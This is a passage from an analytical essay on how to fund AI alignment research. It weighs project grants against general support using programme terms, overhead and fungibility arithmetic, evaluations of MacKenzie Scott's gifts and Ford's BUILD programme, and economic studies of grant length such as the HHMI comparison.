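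Reapplying also takes time. If the first $0.5M pays for six months of work and the funder then takes three months to decide, keeping the team together costs another $0.25M. The average cost rises from $0.95M to $1.2M, and the group may have to find the extra money itself. The funder could avoid the delay by deciding after three months of work, but it would then have only half the evidence.

The paperwork probably costs less than the waiting. If each of the Alignment Project's 800 applicants spent two days on a first application, and each of the 101 on the shortlist spent another 15 days on a full one, the total would be about 3,100 working days. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, that time is worth roughly £1.35M, or 5% of the £27M the fund awarded.

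### What current programmes offer

The table compares the terms of five programmes that give project grants. The figures for the Long-Term Future Fund are the usual ones for EA Funds before the pause.

| Programme | Size | Length | Time to decide | Payment and reporting | Indirect costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (2025) | £50,000 to £1M | 6–24 months, or 4–6 if AISI pays directly | Planned 8–10 weeks from the deadline | Monthly in arrears, with milestone reports and a final evaluation | 20% of labour costs, or a rate the host calculates |
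| Schmidt Sciences (2026) | Up to $1M, or $1M to over $5M | 1–3 years | Deadline in May, decision in summer | Large multi-year projects paid a year at a time, with a yearly report | Up to 10% of the award |
| Foresight Institute (2025) | $10,000 to over $300,000 | Short or multi-year | 8–12 weeks from the deadline | Usually one lump sum, with reports twice a year | Up to 10% of direct costs |
| Open Philanthropy's technical call (2025) | $50,000 to $5M | 6 months to 2 years for a project | 2 weeks for a first reply, then about 2 months after a full proposal | Not stated | Up to 10% of direct costs |
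| Long-Term Future Fund | Usually $5,000 to $100,000 | Not stated | Usually within 21 days | Not stated | Not stated |

The three private funders that state a limit each pay at most about a tenth towards indirect costs. The government-led programme pays more, even though it is strict about everything else.

The programmes also differ in how easily a group can lose the money. Foresight pays most grants in one lump sum, so it cannot stop payment partway through. For larger, multi-year projects, it may pay in tranches, each of which depends on the group completing and reporting its earlier milestones. An Alignment Project grant is less secure, because UK AISI ends the agreement if the researcher moves to another university during the project, even if the work is going well.

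Short projects leave little time to hire. The Alignment Project expected work to begin within about two weeks of signing the agreement, and applicants pointed out that they couldn't recruit anyone that quickly. UK AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into the timetable and ask for a later start if necessary. But if recruitment takes four months of a six-month project, the new researcher has only two months to do the work.

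Funders can also miss their own timetables. AISI planned to tell applicants its decisions by November 19, 2025. The UK government announced the first awards on February 20, 2026, more than five months after the application deadline, although some winners may have heard earlier. AISI also said at the time that applications for a second round would open that summer. The fund's web page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. A group that planned its next stage around the second round would have had to seek other funding.

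Foresight strongly discourages "general proposals", meaning ideas outside its named research directions, not requests for general support. It also says it doesn't fund general AI alignment research. An alignment group has to propose work in an area such as computer security or automated research to get funding.

The Foresight Institute's newer terms, in *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, give priority to people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Foresight considers applications for money alone only in exceptional cases. Typical grants are also smaller, at $30,000 to $100,000. A group based in London would have to send someone to one of the hubs or persuade Foresight to make an exception.

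### Do funders choose worse projects than researchers?

Advocates of general support object that project grants give too much of the decision to people who know less about the work. Funders' own calls for proposals provide some evidence for this. Coefficient Giving listed 21 research areas in its 2025 technical call. It admitted that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, and didn't claim that these were the most important ones. It also set a high bar for some areas, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. A researcher who thought such an approach was the best use of the next two years therefore had a reason to propose something else.

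Funders can reply that they only choose among projects that researchers have designed. They can also bring in outside experts, as both Schmidt Sciences and AISI do. Staged funding can be worthwhile even if the funder's judgement is imperfect. If the funder in the earlier example wrongly drops a fifth of the promising lines and wrongly continues a tenth of the failed ones, the cost per success rises from $3.2M to $4M, still well below the $6.7M of paying in full at the outset. Poor judgement does more damage at the application stage, because the funder never learns what the rejected projects would have found.

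A better reply is that a funder who lets trusted researchers choose the work must first know which researchers to trust. An open call reaches people the funder's staff have never met. AISI's applicants came from 466 institutions, far more than a small team could know well, and the funded projects span fields such as economics, mathematics and cognitive science.

These figures are not conclusive, because AISI doesn't say how many of the 60 winners were new to alignment or unknown to its staff. One winner, LawZero, is a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers in the world, whom AISI could have found without an open call. A funder can also run an open call for general support, as Coefficient Giving and the SFF have done. But an economist with one good idea about alignment has no organisation for a funder to support, so reaching that person usually means offering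 a project grant.

Even funders that run large open calls give much of their money in other ways. Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $40M through its 2025 technical call. Its technical team made more than $150M in grants that year, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by the research training programme MATS. If the call went to plan, it accounted for roughly a quarter of that total.

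Open calls also find only people who already have a project in mind. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, an appeal from Coefficient Giving, reports that funders get no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see, including software to secure AI development and policy work in many important countries. So Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also headhunt founders for projects that nobody has proposed.

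## Does restricting a grant change how the money is spent?

The funder of a project grant can usually check where its money went, but will find it much harder to tell what the group would have spent on the same work without the grant. Money is fungible, so if a funder pays for something the group was going to buy anyway, the group can spend its own money on something else.

### When a restriction binds

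Suppose an alignment group plans to spend $400,000 of its unrestricted money on evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do and how they behave. A funder then gives the group $400,000 that it may spend only on evaluations. The group uses the grant for the evaluations it had already planned, which frees $400,000 of its own money for anything within its mission. If the group spends that money on a conference, the grant has in effect paid for the conference, even though the receipts sent to the funder are genuine.

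With a $1.2M grant, the group can still use the first $400,000 to replace its own money, but it has to spend the other $800,000 on evaluations it hadn't planned. A restriction therefore changes the group's spending only when the grant exceeds what the group would have spent on that purpose anyway.

However, the group would probably have spent part of a $1.2M general support grant on evaluations too. The table shows its total spending on evaluations with each type of grant, assuming it puts half of any extra money it can spend freely into them.

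| Size of grant | If restricted to evaluations | If general support | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4M | $0.6M | $0.6M | None |
| $0.8M | $0.8M | $0.8M | None |
| $1.2M | $1.2M | $1.0M | $0.2M |
| $2.0M | $2.0M | $1.4M | $0.6M |

In the first row, the group puts half of the $400,000 it has freed up back into evaluations, just as it would with general support. On these numbers, any restricted grant of up to $0.8M has the same effect as general support but adds some paperwork. The $1.2M grant produces $800,000 more evaluation work than no grant, but only $200,000 more than general support of the same size. The $200,000 figure is the relevant one for a funder choosing between the two types of grant.

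Restricting a grant changes spending most at groups with little unrestricted money. Suppose a new group with no other money would spend $200,000 of a $400,000 general support grant on evaluations. If the grant is restricted to evaluations, the group has to spend all $400,000 on them, because it has no other money to move from evaluations to other work. New groups are also the most likely to get project grants.

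Over several years, this can shift a group's agenda towards the work funders will pay for. Suppose a group wants to split its work equally between evaluations and theory. It has $200,000 of unrestricted money and wins $1M in evaluation grants. Even if it spends all its unrestricted money on theory, theory gets only a sixth of the total. A year later, most of its staff and published work are in evaluations, so its strongest application is for more evaluations. A funder who thinks evaluations matter more than theory will be pleased with this. But if the researchers were right that theory deserved an equal share, the group will have neglected it without anyone deciding to.

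Some funders, such as AISI's Challenge Fund, try to avoid paying for work that a group had already planned. But the group writes its own plans, and if it expects to find a funder for evaluations, it has a reason to leave them out.

### Projects that use up free money

A project grant can also leave a group with less unrestricted money. Suppose a project has $1M of direct costs and $250,000 of indirect costs. The funder pays the direct costs plus 10%, or $100,000, toward the indirect costs, and the group has to cover the other $150,000. If it wins five such grants, it has raised $5.5M but needs $750,000 of unrestricted money to do the work.

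If the group has only $450,000 of unrestricted money, it can properly support three of the five projects. Turning down the other two grants would mean refusing $2.2M, so it might well accept all five and put off hiring an accountant.

The size of the shortfall depends on the funder's formula. Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs at 10% of the whole award, which comes to $111,000 here. AISI's standard rate is 20% of labour costs, which would come to $160,000 if salaries made up $800,000 of the direct costs, still leaving the group $90,000 short per project.

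A funder could fairly object to paying a full share of overheads for one small extra project, since the group already has an office and an accountant. But a group that takes on $5M of new work will probably need a bigger office and more administrative staff.

Goggins Gregory and Howard (2009), in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, argue that this kind of shortfall perpetuates itself. Both worked at the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits. In their account, funders start with unrealistic expectations of what it costs to run an organisation. Nonprofits feel pressure to meet them, so they spend too little on overhead and report less than they spend. Funders see the low figures and expect them to continue.

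They looked most closely at the real costs of four American nonprofits that served young people. These groups reported overhead rates of 13% to 22%, but their actual rates were 17% to 35%. The example above assumes that overhead is 20% of total costs. At 17%, the five projects would need about $0.5M of unrestricted money, and at 35% they would need $2.2M.

Four groups are a small sample, but there is broader evidence of misreporting. Goggins Gregory and Howard cite a study of more than 220,000 nonprofit tax forms, in which over a third of the organisations reported no fundraising costs and one in eight reported no management costs. A finance chief also told them about a similar organisation that charged 70% of its finance director's time to programmes. So one effect of a cap on overhead is that groups reclassify their costs, which changes the accounts but not what the money buys.

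The evidence for the cycle as a whole is weaker. It shows that many nonprofits underreport overhead and that some go without basic equipment, but it doesn't prove that funders' expectations cause either problem. Still, alignment funders do some of what Goggins Gregory and Howard criticized. The two found that foundations paid an average of 10% to 15% of each grant for indirect costs, and the private alignment funders that publish a limit pay about 10% or less. Bridgespan's *Pay-What-It-Takes Philanthropy* (2016) repeated the complaint about flat rates seven years after the original article.

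Individual donors dislike overhead too. In a 2001 survey that Goggins Gregory and Howard cite, more than half of American adults thought nonprofits should keep it to 20% or less. The charity Smile Train addressed this by telling donors that its founding supporters paid all other costs, so all of the donors' money went to programmes. In experiments published in 2014, Uri Gneezy and colleagues found that overhead put donors off when their own gifts had to pay for it, but not when someone else had already covered it. A large alignment funder could likewise give a group enough general support to cover its indirect costs, so that smaller donors could pay for projects without creating a shortfall.

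### What groups do with unrestricted money

The largest body of evidence on unrestricted giving comes from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott's gifts of more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations in five years. Recipients could spend the money on anything, at any time. The Center for Effective Philanthropy studied the results for three years. Fortune (2022) reported that the center heard from 277 of more than 700 recipients in the first year, and that 98% were putting money into new or existing programmes.

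*Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), the final report, is based on a survey of 813 recipients, 43% of those eligible. The table shows some of the ways they had spent, or planned to spend, part of the gift.

| Use of the gift | Share of recipients |
|---|---|
| Improve existing programmes | 62% |
| Start new programmes | 61% |
| Build financial reserves | 56% |
| Upgrade technology | 47% |
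| Raise staff salaries | 37% |
| Pay off debt | 7% |

About half of the recipients spent the largest share on programmes. Many also bought things that a project grant would rarely pay for, such as reserves and better technology for the whole organisation. The gifts were large enough for a restriction to have mattered. The median gift was $5M, or 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year, which is more than most groups would have planned to spend on any one project. The results are therefore more relevant to a grant like Redwood's $70M than to a $100,000 grant to an established lab.

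Of the recipients, 70% said the gift had significantly strengthened their ability to achieve their mission, or would do so, and another 23% said it had done so moderately. But few had tested this rigorously. Only 24% were carrying out an impact evaluation of the work, 2% were running a randomised trial, and 32% were collecting no information about the gift's effect on the people they served.

Smith Arrillaga and colleagues also compared tax filings, which don't depend on what recipients say about themselves. They matched about 1,000 recipients with a larger group of nonprofits that had similar budgets, causes and sources of income but had received no gift from Scott. Two years after the gift, the recipients' median spending had grown by nearly 50%, against about 25% for the other nonprofits. The recipients also had twice as many months of reserves.

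This comparison has several weaknesses. Scott's team chose organisations partly for their stable finances and experienced leaders, so they might have grown faster than the comparison group even without her money. The comparison group's figures run from 2020 to 2023, while the recipients' figures start in the year before each gift, which could be as early as 2019. The growth rates aren't adjusted for inflation, which makes this mismatch worse. Only 512 recipients had filings for the second year after the gift, about half the number at the start.

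Even a perfect match on these terms would not isolate the effect of removing restrictions, because the comparison group received no gift. A nonprofit that gets $5M will almost certainly spend more than one that doesn't, whether or not the gift is restricted. To test the restriction itself, a funder would have to give two similar sets of nonprofits the same amount of money, restrict only one set's grants, and compare the results. Ideally, it would assign the restrictions at random.

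The Ford Foundation's BUILD programme, which began in 2016, is closer to what advocates of multi-year support recommend. It gave five-year grants that combined general support with money for strengthening the organisation, and eventually reached more than 560 organisations in 47 countries, according to the foundation. The programme has since ended (Devex, *The Ford Foundation’s BUILD initiative is over — but its influence isn't*). Ford commissioned a first evaluation, *BUILD Developmental Evaluation* (Bisiaux and Dwyer-Voss, 2022), and then a second to look for longer-term effects.

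The second evaluation, *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025), drew on 110 usable responses to a survey sent to 289 grantees. It also drew on interviews with 27 grantees, four focus groups and checks of some claims against outside sources. Of survey respondents, 83% said BUILD had contributed "to a large extent" to their ability to achieve their mission, up from 70% in 2021.

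The financial results were more modest. Unrestricted reserves rose at 17 of the 22 grantees for which the evaluators found enough accounts, and fell at the other five. The typical grantee could now run for about ten months on its reserves, but the median increase was only 0.9 months. Some groups had grown so much that their larger reserves covered little extra time.

BUILD also caused problems. The share of grantees reporting no negative effects on their financial resilience fell from half in 2021 to 15% in 2024. The most common complaints were uncertainty about what would follow the grant (38%) and growth that they couldn't sustain after it ended (30%). The survey is more believable because grantees were willing to tell Ford's evaluators about these problems.

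Groups that relied on BUILD for more than 30% of their budgets were more likely to report that it contributed a lot to their work. Groups in poorer countries were also more likely to report this than groups in the United States. Dwyer-Voss and colleagues suggest that long, flexible grants are scarcer in poorer countries. That fits the evaluation example, in which unrestricted money makes the most difference to a group that has little of it. But a large grant of any kind would also matter more to a group with few other funders.

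Neither survey can separate the effect of flexible terms from the effect of more money. Recipients also can't know how well they would have done under different terms. The BUILD team asked interviewees to imagine restricted, yearly grants, but their answers are poor evidence of what would have happened. Both programmes' funders also chose organisations they already thought were good, so even accurate reports of success might not apply to the groups they passed over.

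Recipients also have reasons to answer favourably, since they may be grateful or hope for more money. That hope was reasonable in Scott's case, as 65% of her grants in December 2025 went to organisations she had funded before, according to Panorama Global. The researchers were not entirely independent of Scott either, because the Center for Effective Philanthropy had received $10M from her. However, it left itself out of the survey and paid for the study with money from other donors, including the Ford Foundation.

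Dwyer-Voss and colleagues say the nature of Ford's grantmaking made a control group impossible. That may be true of BUILD, but a funder with more good applicants than money could choose some by lottery and follow the rest as a comparison group.

These findings transfer only partly to alignment research. Only 8% of the Scott recipients described themselves as research organisations, and more than half provided direct services. A direct-service charity can count the meals it serves or the patients it treats, but an alignment group can't measure how much safer it has made AI. The surveys are some evidence that groups use unrestricted money sensibly, but little evidence on whether researchers choose better projects than funders do, which is the main point in dispute.

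### When another funder would have paid

A grant can free up other funders' money as well as the group's own. Suppose Coefficient Giving is ready to give a group $3M, which is all the group can use well. If a smaller donor first gives $500,000 of general support, Coefficient gives only $2.5M. The group is no better off, and the smaller donor has in effect given $500,000 to Coefficient's next grantee. A project grant can have the same effect if it pays for work that Coefficient's money would have covered.

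This gives each funder a reason to wait. Suppose two funders have $1M each, and an alignment group needs $1M. Each funder values the group's work at 3 points. Each also has a favourite project, which costs $1M and is worth 2 points to that funder and nothing to the other. If both agree to pay for the group, each gives it $0.5M and spends the remaining $0.5M on half of its own favourite project. The table shows the first funder's points, then the second's.

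| | Second funder pays | Second funder waits |
|---|---|---|
| First funder pays | 4 and 4 | 3 and 5 |
| First funder waits | 5 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

Each funder does best if it waits and the other pays. If both wait, the nonprofit gets nothing, which is the worst result for everyone. Even if one eventually pays, the nonprofit may have lost staff by then.

The Scott and BUILD surveys suggest that a large gift often attracts other money rather than displacing it. About half of Scott's recipients thought they had gained funders because of her gift, and only 7% said a funder had told them it was stopping because of it. More than 60% used the gift as evidence of their credibility. Among BUILD grantees, 76% said the grant helped them find new funding, while 4% said funders gave it as a reason to refuse them.

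However, funders don't always give their reasons. In the Center for Effective Philanthropy's separate survey of 243 foundation leaders, 16% said a gift from Scott would make them less likely to support an organisation. Displacement may be more common in alignment, where a handful of funders supply most of the money and often know one another's plans. But when one alignment funder displaces another, the second will often give the money to a different alignment group, so the field loses little, although the first funder has less say over where its money goes.

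The SFF's matching pledges are one way to discourage waiting, because a donor who waits can no longer assume that the SFF will fill the funding gap.

Lightcone Commons, a funding platform launched in 2026, tries to remove the advantage of giving last. Its home page, *The commons without the tragedy*, contrasts charity with investing, where the first backers of a good company get the most equity for their money. Its solution is to have funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round.

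Suppose one funder is giving $6M in a round and another is giving $2M. The larger funder would give a group up to $600,000, and the smaller one up to $400,000. They split the first $400,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $300,000 and the smaller one $100,000. The larger funder then pays the remaining $200,000 alone.

The platform runs on a version of the SFF's method. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that each participant draws a curve showing how much they value each additional dollar to each organisation. The software then has them take turns giving to the organisation where they value the next dollar most. Funders can follow the recommendations of evaluators, such as Mowshowitz, or choose organisations directly. They can see where their money would go before committing any, and they pay a 5% fee on top of their grants.

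Splitting the cost makes it cheaper to support a popular group, but a funder can still save money by hiding its interest. If the smaller funder in the example pretended not to care about the group, the larger one would pay the full $600,000, and the smaller one would keep $100,000 for its other projects. The smaller funder could also put less money into the round and give the rest elsewhere, since a funder with a smaller budget pays a smaller share of each group's cost.

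Evaluators can do the same. In a conversation with Austin Chen, Oliver Habryka, who created Lightcone Commons, warned that a recommender may rank a good group low because they expect others to support it. The SFF's funders decide after the recommenders, partly to look for this and give less money to anyone who does it. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the new platform somewhat, but thinks it would be obvious if they did.

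That seems plausible when the participants know one another and expect to meet again in the next round. It may be harder to sustain if the platform attracts many new donors, as its founders hope. Lightcone Commons also can't split costs with funders who stay outside it, so a donor who expects one of them to pay still has a reason to wait. Mowshowitz expected the first round to distribute about $20M, a small amount compared with what Coefficient Giving gives in a year.

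## Do longer grants change the research?

Advocates of multi-year grants expect them to change which research a group attempts, as well as how secure its staff feel. A group that has to show results within a year may avoid an idea that will probably fail, even if success would be very valuable. This is hard to test on alignment groups because they are few and mostly young, so the best evidence comes from economists' studies of academic scientists.

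### Why a yearly review favours the known method

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) models a worker who chooses between a well-known method and an untested one. The untested method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, the worker learns that it is better and can keep using it. Economists call trying the new method exploration and sticking with the old one exploitation. Exploration reduces output now but provides information that is useful later.

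Suppose an alignment group has a known method that yields 1 unit of useful research a year. A new method has a 30% chance of yielding 3 units a year. Otherwise it yields nothing, and the group goes back to the known method after a year. Over one year, the new method yields 30% × 3 = 0.9 units on average, slightly less than the known method. Over two years, trying the new method first yields 30% × 6 + 70% × 1 = 2.5 units on average, compared with 2 from the known method alone.

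Now suppose the funder reviews the group after one year and renews only if it has produced something. If the new method fails, the group closes before it can go back to the known method, so the new method is worth only 30% × 6 = 1.8 units. The known method is still worth 2 and guarantees renewal, so the group will sensibly choose it, although the funder would get more research on average if the group took the risk.

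| Years of work | Known method | New method, if the funder tolerates a failed first year | New method, if a failed first year ends the funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.3 | 4.5 |

If the funder tolerates failure, a new method with a 20% chance of success is worth trying over two years, and one with a 9% chance is nearly worth trying over five. If a failed first year ends the funding, a method needs at least a 33% chance of success to be worth trying, no matter how many years of funding a successful group can expect.

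In this example, the funder's reaction to failure matters more than the grant's stated length. A one-year grant works as well as a two-year grant if the group trusts the funder to renew after an honest failure. The longer grant also loses its advantage if the second tranche depends on the first year's output.

A funder may find it hard to keep a promise to tolerate failure, because once a project has failed, another group may look like a better use of the money. In Manso's model, a funder can sometimes encourage more exploration by committing in advance not to stop funding, even when stopping would later be efficient. The earlier calculation of the savings from stopping early left out this effect because it assumed the group would attempt the same research either way.

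Tolerating failure can also encourage idleness. The worker in Manso's model can choose to do nothing, and a year of idleness looks the same as a year of honest failure. Manso's solution is to forgive early failure but reward later success, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. For a grant, this suggests a lenient first review and a demanding second one.

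Some experimental evidence supports this. In a laboratory study, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso gave people a task in which they could explore or stick with what they knew. A pay scheme that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success led to more innovation than either ordinary performance pay or a fixed wage. Of the three schemes, the fixed wage most resembles a long grant with no review, so the experiment is better evidence for long grants with a serious late review than for unconditional money.

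Manso also found that workers need timely feedback to explore well. The example assumes that the group knows after one year whether the new method has failed. If it takes two years to find out, the new method is worth only 1.8 units over that time, even with a tolerant funder. Slow feedback is a problem in alignment, where a method can look good on today's models and fail on more capable ones.

Exploration is worth more when several groups can use the result. Suppose a funder supports three groups, and one of them tries the new method for a year. If it works, all three use it in the second year. On average, the three groups produce 7.7 units over two years, compared with 6 if they all stick with the known method. The gain is 1.7 units, while a group working alone would gain 0.5. A funder with many grantees, such as Coefficient Giving, therefore has reason to accept more failures than any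 one group would.

### Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known test of these ideas is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009). It compares American biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit that supports selected scientists at their own universities, with similar scientists who relied mainly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder.

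| | HHMI investigators | Standard NIH grant (R01) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length | 5 years | 3 years |
| First review | Lenient | Same as any other review |
| If the funder does not renew | Two more years of reduced funding | Funding ends |
| Feedback | Detailed, from leading scientists | Varies widely |
| What the funder chooses | A person | A project |

HHMI's reviews were close to what Manso recommends. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second. Scientists who had published more were more likely to pass the second review, but not the first.

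Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young biologists. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as highly cited papers, NIH funding, gender and type of laboratory. They dropped 49 scientists who had no good match and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI investigators. They then compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

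By the study's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number in the most cited 5% of papers by 55%, and the number in the most cited 1% by 97%. The subject keywords on HHMI investigators' later papers also overlapped about 10% less with those on their earlier ones, which suggests that the investigators moved further into new topics.

Azoulay and colleagues also report that HHMI investigators had more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. On comparable estimates, they had 31% to 37% more flops than the prize winners, but their total output was also about 26% higher, so flops were only a slightly larger share of their papers. If HHMI had simply picked better scientists, we would expect fewer flops, so the increase is some evidence that the investigators' work changed. The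 rise in very highly cited papers is much stronger evidence.

The two groups' output was similar for about three years after the appointments, and HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. When Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about this, some said they had waited until their first renewal before branching out, while others had been keen to start new projects at once. So even a five-year appointment with a lenient review did not make every scientist feel safe enough to take risks immediately.

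It is impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the longer appointments, because HHMI investigators also had more freedom, better feedback and generous budgets. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. Their laboratories may also have attracted good students.

Selection could also explain the result, because HHMI may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do bold work anyway. Azoulay and colleagues reply that universities nominate the candidates, so adventurous scientists couldn't simply apply, and that the two groups' earlier work was about equally novel. This makes selection less likely to be the full explanation, but doesn't rule it out. The study is decent evidence that HHMI's whole package helps exceptional scientists, but weak evidence about the effect of grant length alone.

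The geneticist Mario Capecchi showed that a scientist can take a big risk on an ordinary project grant. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. Its reviewers thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was hopeless, and the NIH gave him the grant but advised him to drop that project. He put almost all his effort into it, had strong results within four years, and shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007. By his own account, his funding would have ended abruptly if he had failed. The NIH's light enforcement let him take the risk, but the threat of losing funding at renewal would have put off a more cautious scientist.

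### A survey that separates money from time

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, avoided the problem of bundled terms by using hypothetical grants. They asked each of 4,175 American professors to imagine a grant that could be spent on any research, with a random size from $100,000 to $2M and a random length from two to ten years. The professors then picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

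| Change | Share who chose it | Effect of doubling the grant's length |
|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 points |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 points |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 points |
| Pursue less related projects | 33% | +0.6 points |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 points |

Only the effect on speed was clearly different from zero. Professors with longer grants cared less about working fast, which could mean more careful research or just slower research. On these estimates, extending a grant from three years to five would raise the share choosing riskier projects by about 0.6 percentage points, or about 2 points at the top of the usual margin of error.

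Longer grants made only tenured professors, who have permanent jobs, more willing to take risks. Doubling the grant length raised the share choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors face a tenure decision on a fixed timetable, so an extra year or two of grant money doesn't help them much.

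Larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing projects. They may also have made professors less likely to start work in new directions, though the evidence for this is weaker. One explanation is that starting something new requires people with scarce skills, such as a particular kind of postdoc, who are hard to hire quickly even with more money.

Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for more time. On average, professors valued $607,000 over eight years as much as $782,000 over three and a half. Myers and Tham estimated that professors would give up about $57,000, or 7% of the grant, for one more year. Professors valued a 1% increase in money three to four times as much as a 1% increase in time.

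An alignment group would probably find that trade much less attractive. The trade would cut annual funding by two thirds, from about $223,000 to $76,000. The professors in the survey earned an average of $157,000, of which only $25,000 depended on outside funding, so most of them would still have been paid. A nonprofit that pays its researchers from the grant would have to lay people off. When alignment groups ask for longer grants, they usually want the same amount each year for more years, which makes the total grant larger.

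Only 3.3% of the professors invited to take the survey completed it, although they resembled the others in publications and funding. They had nothing at stake in their answers, and they may not know how a grant would change their work. Because everyone had to pick exactly two changes, the results show only how priorities shift, not whether professors would do more or better research. Still, the survey isolates the effect of grant length, which the HHMI study can't do, and it should lower expectations of what adding a year or two to a grant can do by itself.

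### Other evidence on longer and freer grants

*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports that Veugelers and colleagues found that winning a European Research Council grant made early-career scientists more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants. They found no such effect for advanced researchers. This makes it harder to conclude that only people with secure jobs respond to better funding. It doesn't directly contradict Myers and Tham, though, because they looked at the effect of a grant's length, not the effect of getting one.

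A Japanese study comes closer to comparing project grants with general support. Wang and colleagues (2018) compared papers funded by competitive project grants with papers funded by block funding, which institutions distribute internally. The project-funded papers were more novel on average, but only among high-status scientists. Among low-status scientists, they were less novel. The study can't establish cause and effect, as *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) warns. If the pattern is causal, though, freedom from project competitions would most help low-status scientists, whom funders are least likely to trust with unrestricted money.

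The NIH has also tried longer and more flexible grants, through the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) from its National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS). The award generally lasts five years and is meant to give scientists more stability and flexibility, according to NIGMS's *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)*. It doesn't tie them to a fixed set of research aims. In return, they accept an average funding cut of about 12%, according to AAMC's *NIH funds more long-term grants*.

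Some MIRA holders are enthusiastic. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for changes in science funding, quotes the geneticist Justin Cotney, whose field gets better techniques every few months. He says the award lets him adopt them as they appear and work on riskier projects instead of spending most of his time on grant applications. Alignment research also changes within months, so his experience seems relevant. However, an advocate chose the quotation, and much of the benefit he describes comes from flexibility, since a five-year grant that tied him to the techniques of its first year would have helped him little.

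Career figures are encouraging but don't measure research direction. *From improvised to intentional*, a paper on the careers of doctors who do research, reports that nearly 80% of MIRA grants win renewal. It also describes a National Cancer Institute award that adds two years to the usual five for scientists early in their careers. Recipients' success in winning a second major grant rose by nearly 40%. The extra time may have helped, but stronger scientists may have been more likely to get it. Winning another NIH grant is also a poor sign of bold research if NIH reviewers prefer safe work.

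Committing several years of money at once leaves less for other applicants. In 2025 the number of scientists winning standard NIH grants fell from 7,720 to 5,885, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. NIH leaders said a new requirement to pay for multi-year grants up front had probably contributed to fewer early-career researchers getting grants. More people also applied, so the requirement explains only part of the fall in success rates.

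Much of this cost is temporary. Suppose a funder spends $30M a year on three-year grants of $1M a year, which lets it start ten new grants each year. If it switches to paying each grant in full upfront, it still owes $20M on old grants in the first year and can afford only three new ones. It can afford about seven the next year and ten again from the third year on. But a promising group turned down in the first year may not survive until the third.

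*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024), a review of research on grantmaking, stresses that committing money in stages helps ensure scientists use it productively. This is compatible with Manso's conclusion if each stage depends on whether the group made a serious attempt and learned something, but conflicts with it if each stage depends on success.

### Researchers without tenure

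Longer grants could make researchers at alignment nonprofits bolder, although one reading of Myers and Tham suggests they would do little because these nonprofits don't offer tenure. The funder's renewal decision largely determines whether a nonprofit researcher keeps their job, and a longer grant delays that decision. An untenured professor also has to satisfy a university, whose decision a longer grant doesn't delay, so the effect could be larger at a nonprofit.

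This argument is plausible but untested. A three-year grant removes the pressure to impress the funder this year, but it doesn't remove the pressure to publish, because many alignment researchers may later want a job at an AI company or a university, which will judge them on their published work.

Testimony from people around the field supports the idea that insecurity matters. *ryancarey's shortform* is a set of posts on a forum for the effective altruism movement, whose donors fund much AI safety work. In it, ryancarey writes that many people in the movement get by on short grants and contracts, and that even those with jobs may work for organisations without a steady income. He thinks grantmakers may overlook this because they generally have something close to permanent jobs. He adds that some people have gone years without being refused a grant but still have to apply annually. For them,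 a longer commitment would cost the funder little, since it was going to give them the money anyway.

But his complaint is about job security, and it doesn't show that insecurity led anyone to choose worse research. Mowshowitz's account, described earlier, of researchers choosing work that outsiders can easily judge is more relevant. It is also testimony, though, and it comes from a grant evaluator and writer rather than a researcher who dropped an ambitious project to win a renewal. A funder could learn more from an anonymous survey asking its grantees which projects they would start if their next renewal were certain.

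Longer grants could also change the research by changing who does it. Myers and Tham think this matters more than any effect on the people who already have grants. The economics paper *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) notes that stable funding may encourage innovation partly because it lets scientists plan whom to hire. If longer grants help alignment groups hire, as advocates argue, the groups might do more ambitious work even if their current staff became no more willing to take risks.

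### If powerful AI comes soon

Funders who expect very powerful AI soon have a reason to want quick results, as the Foresight Institute does. The same reasoning applies in Manso's model, where exploration is worth more when there are more years to use what it reveals.

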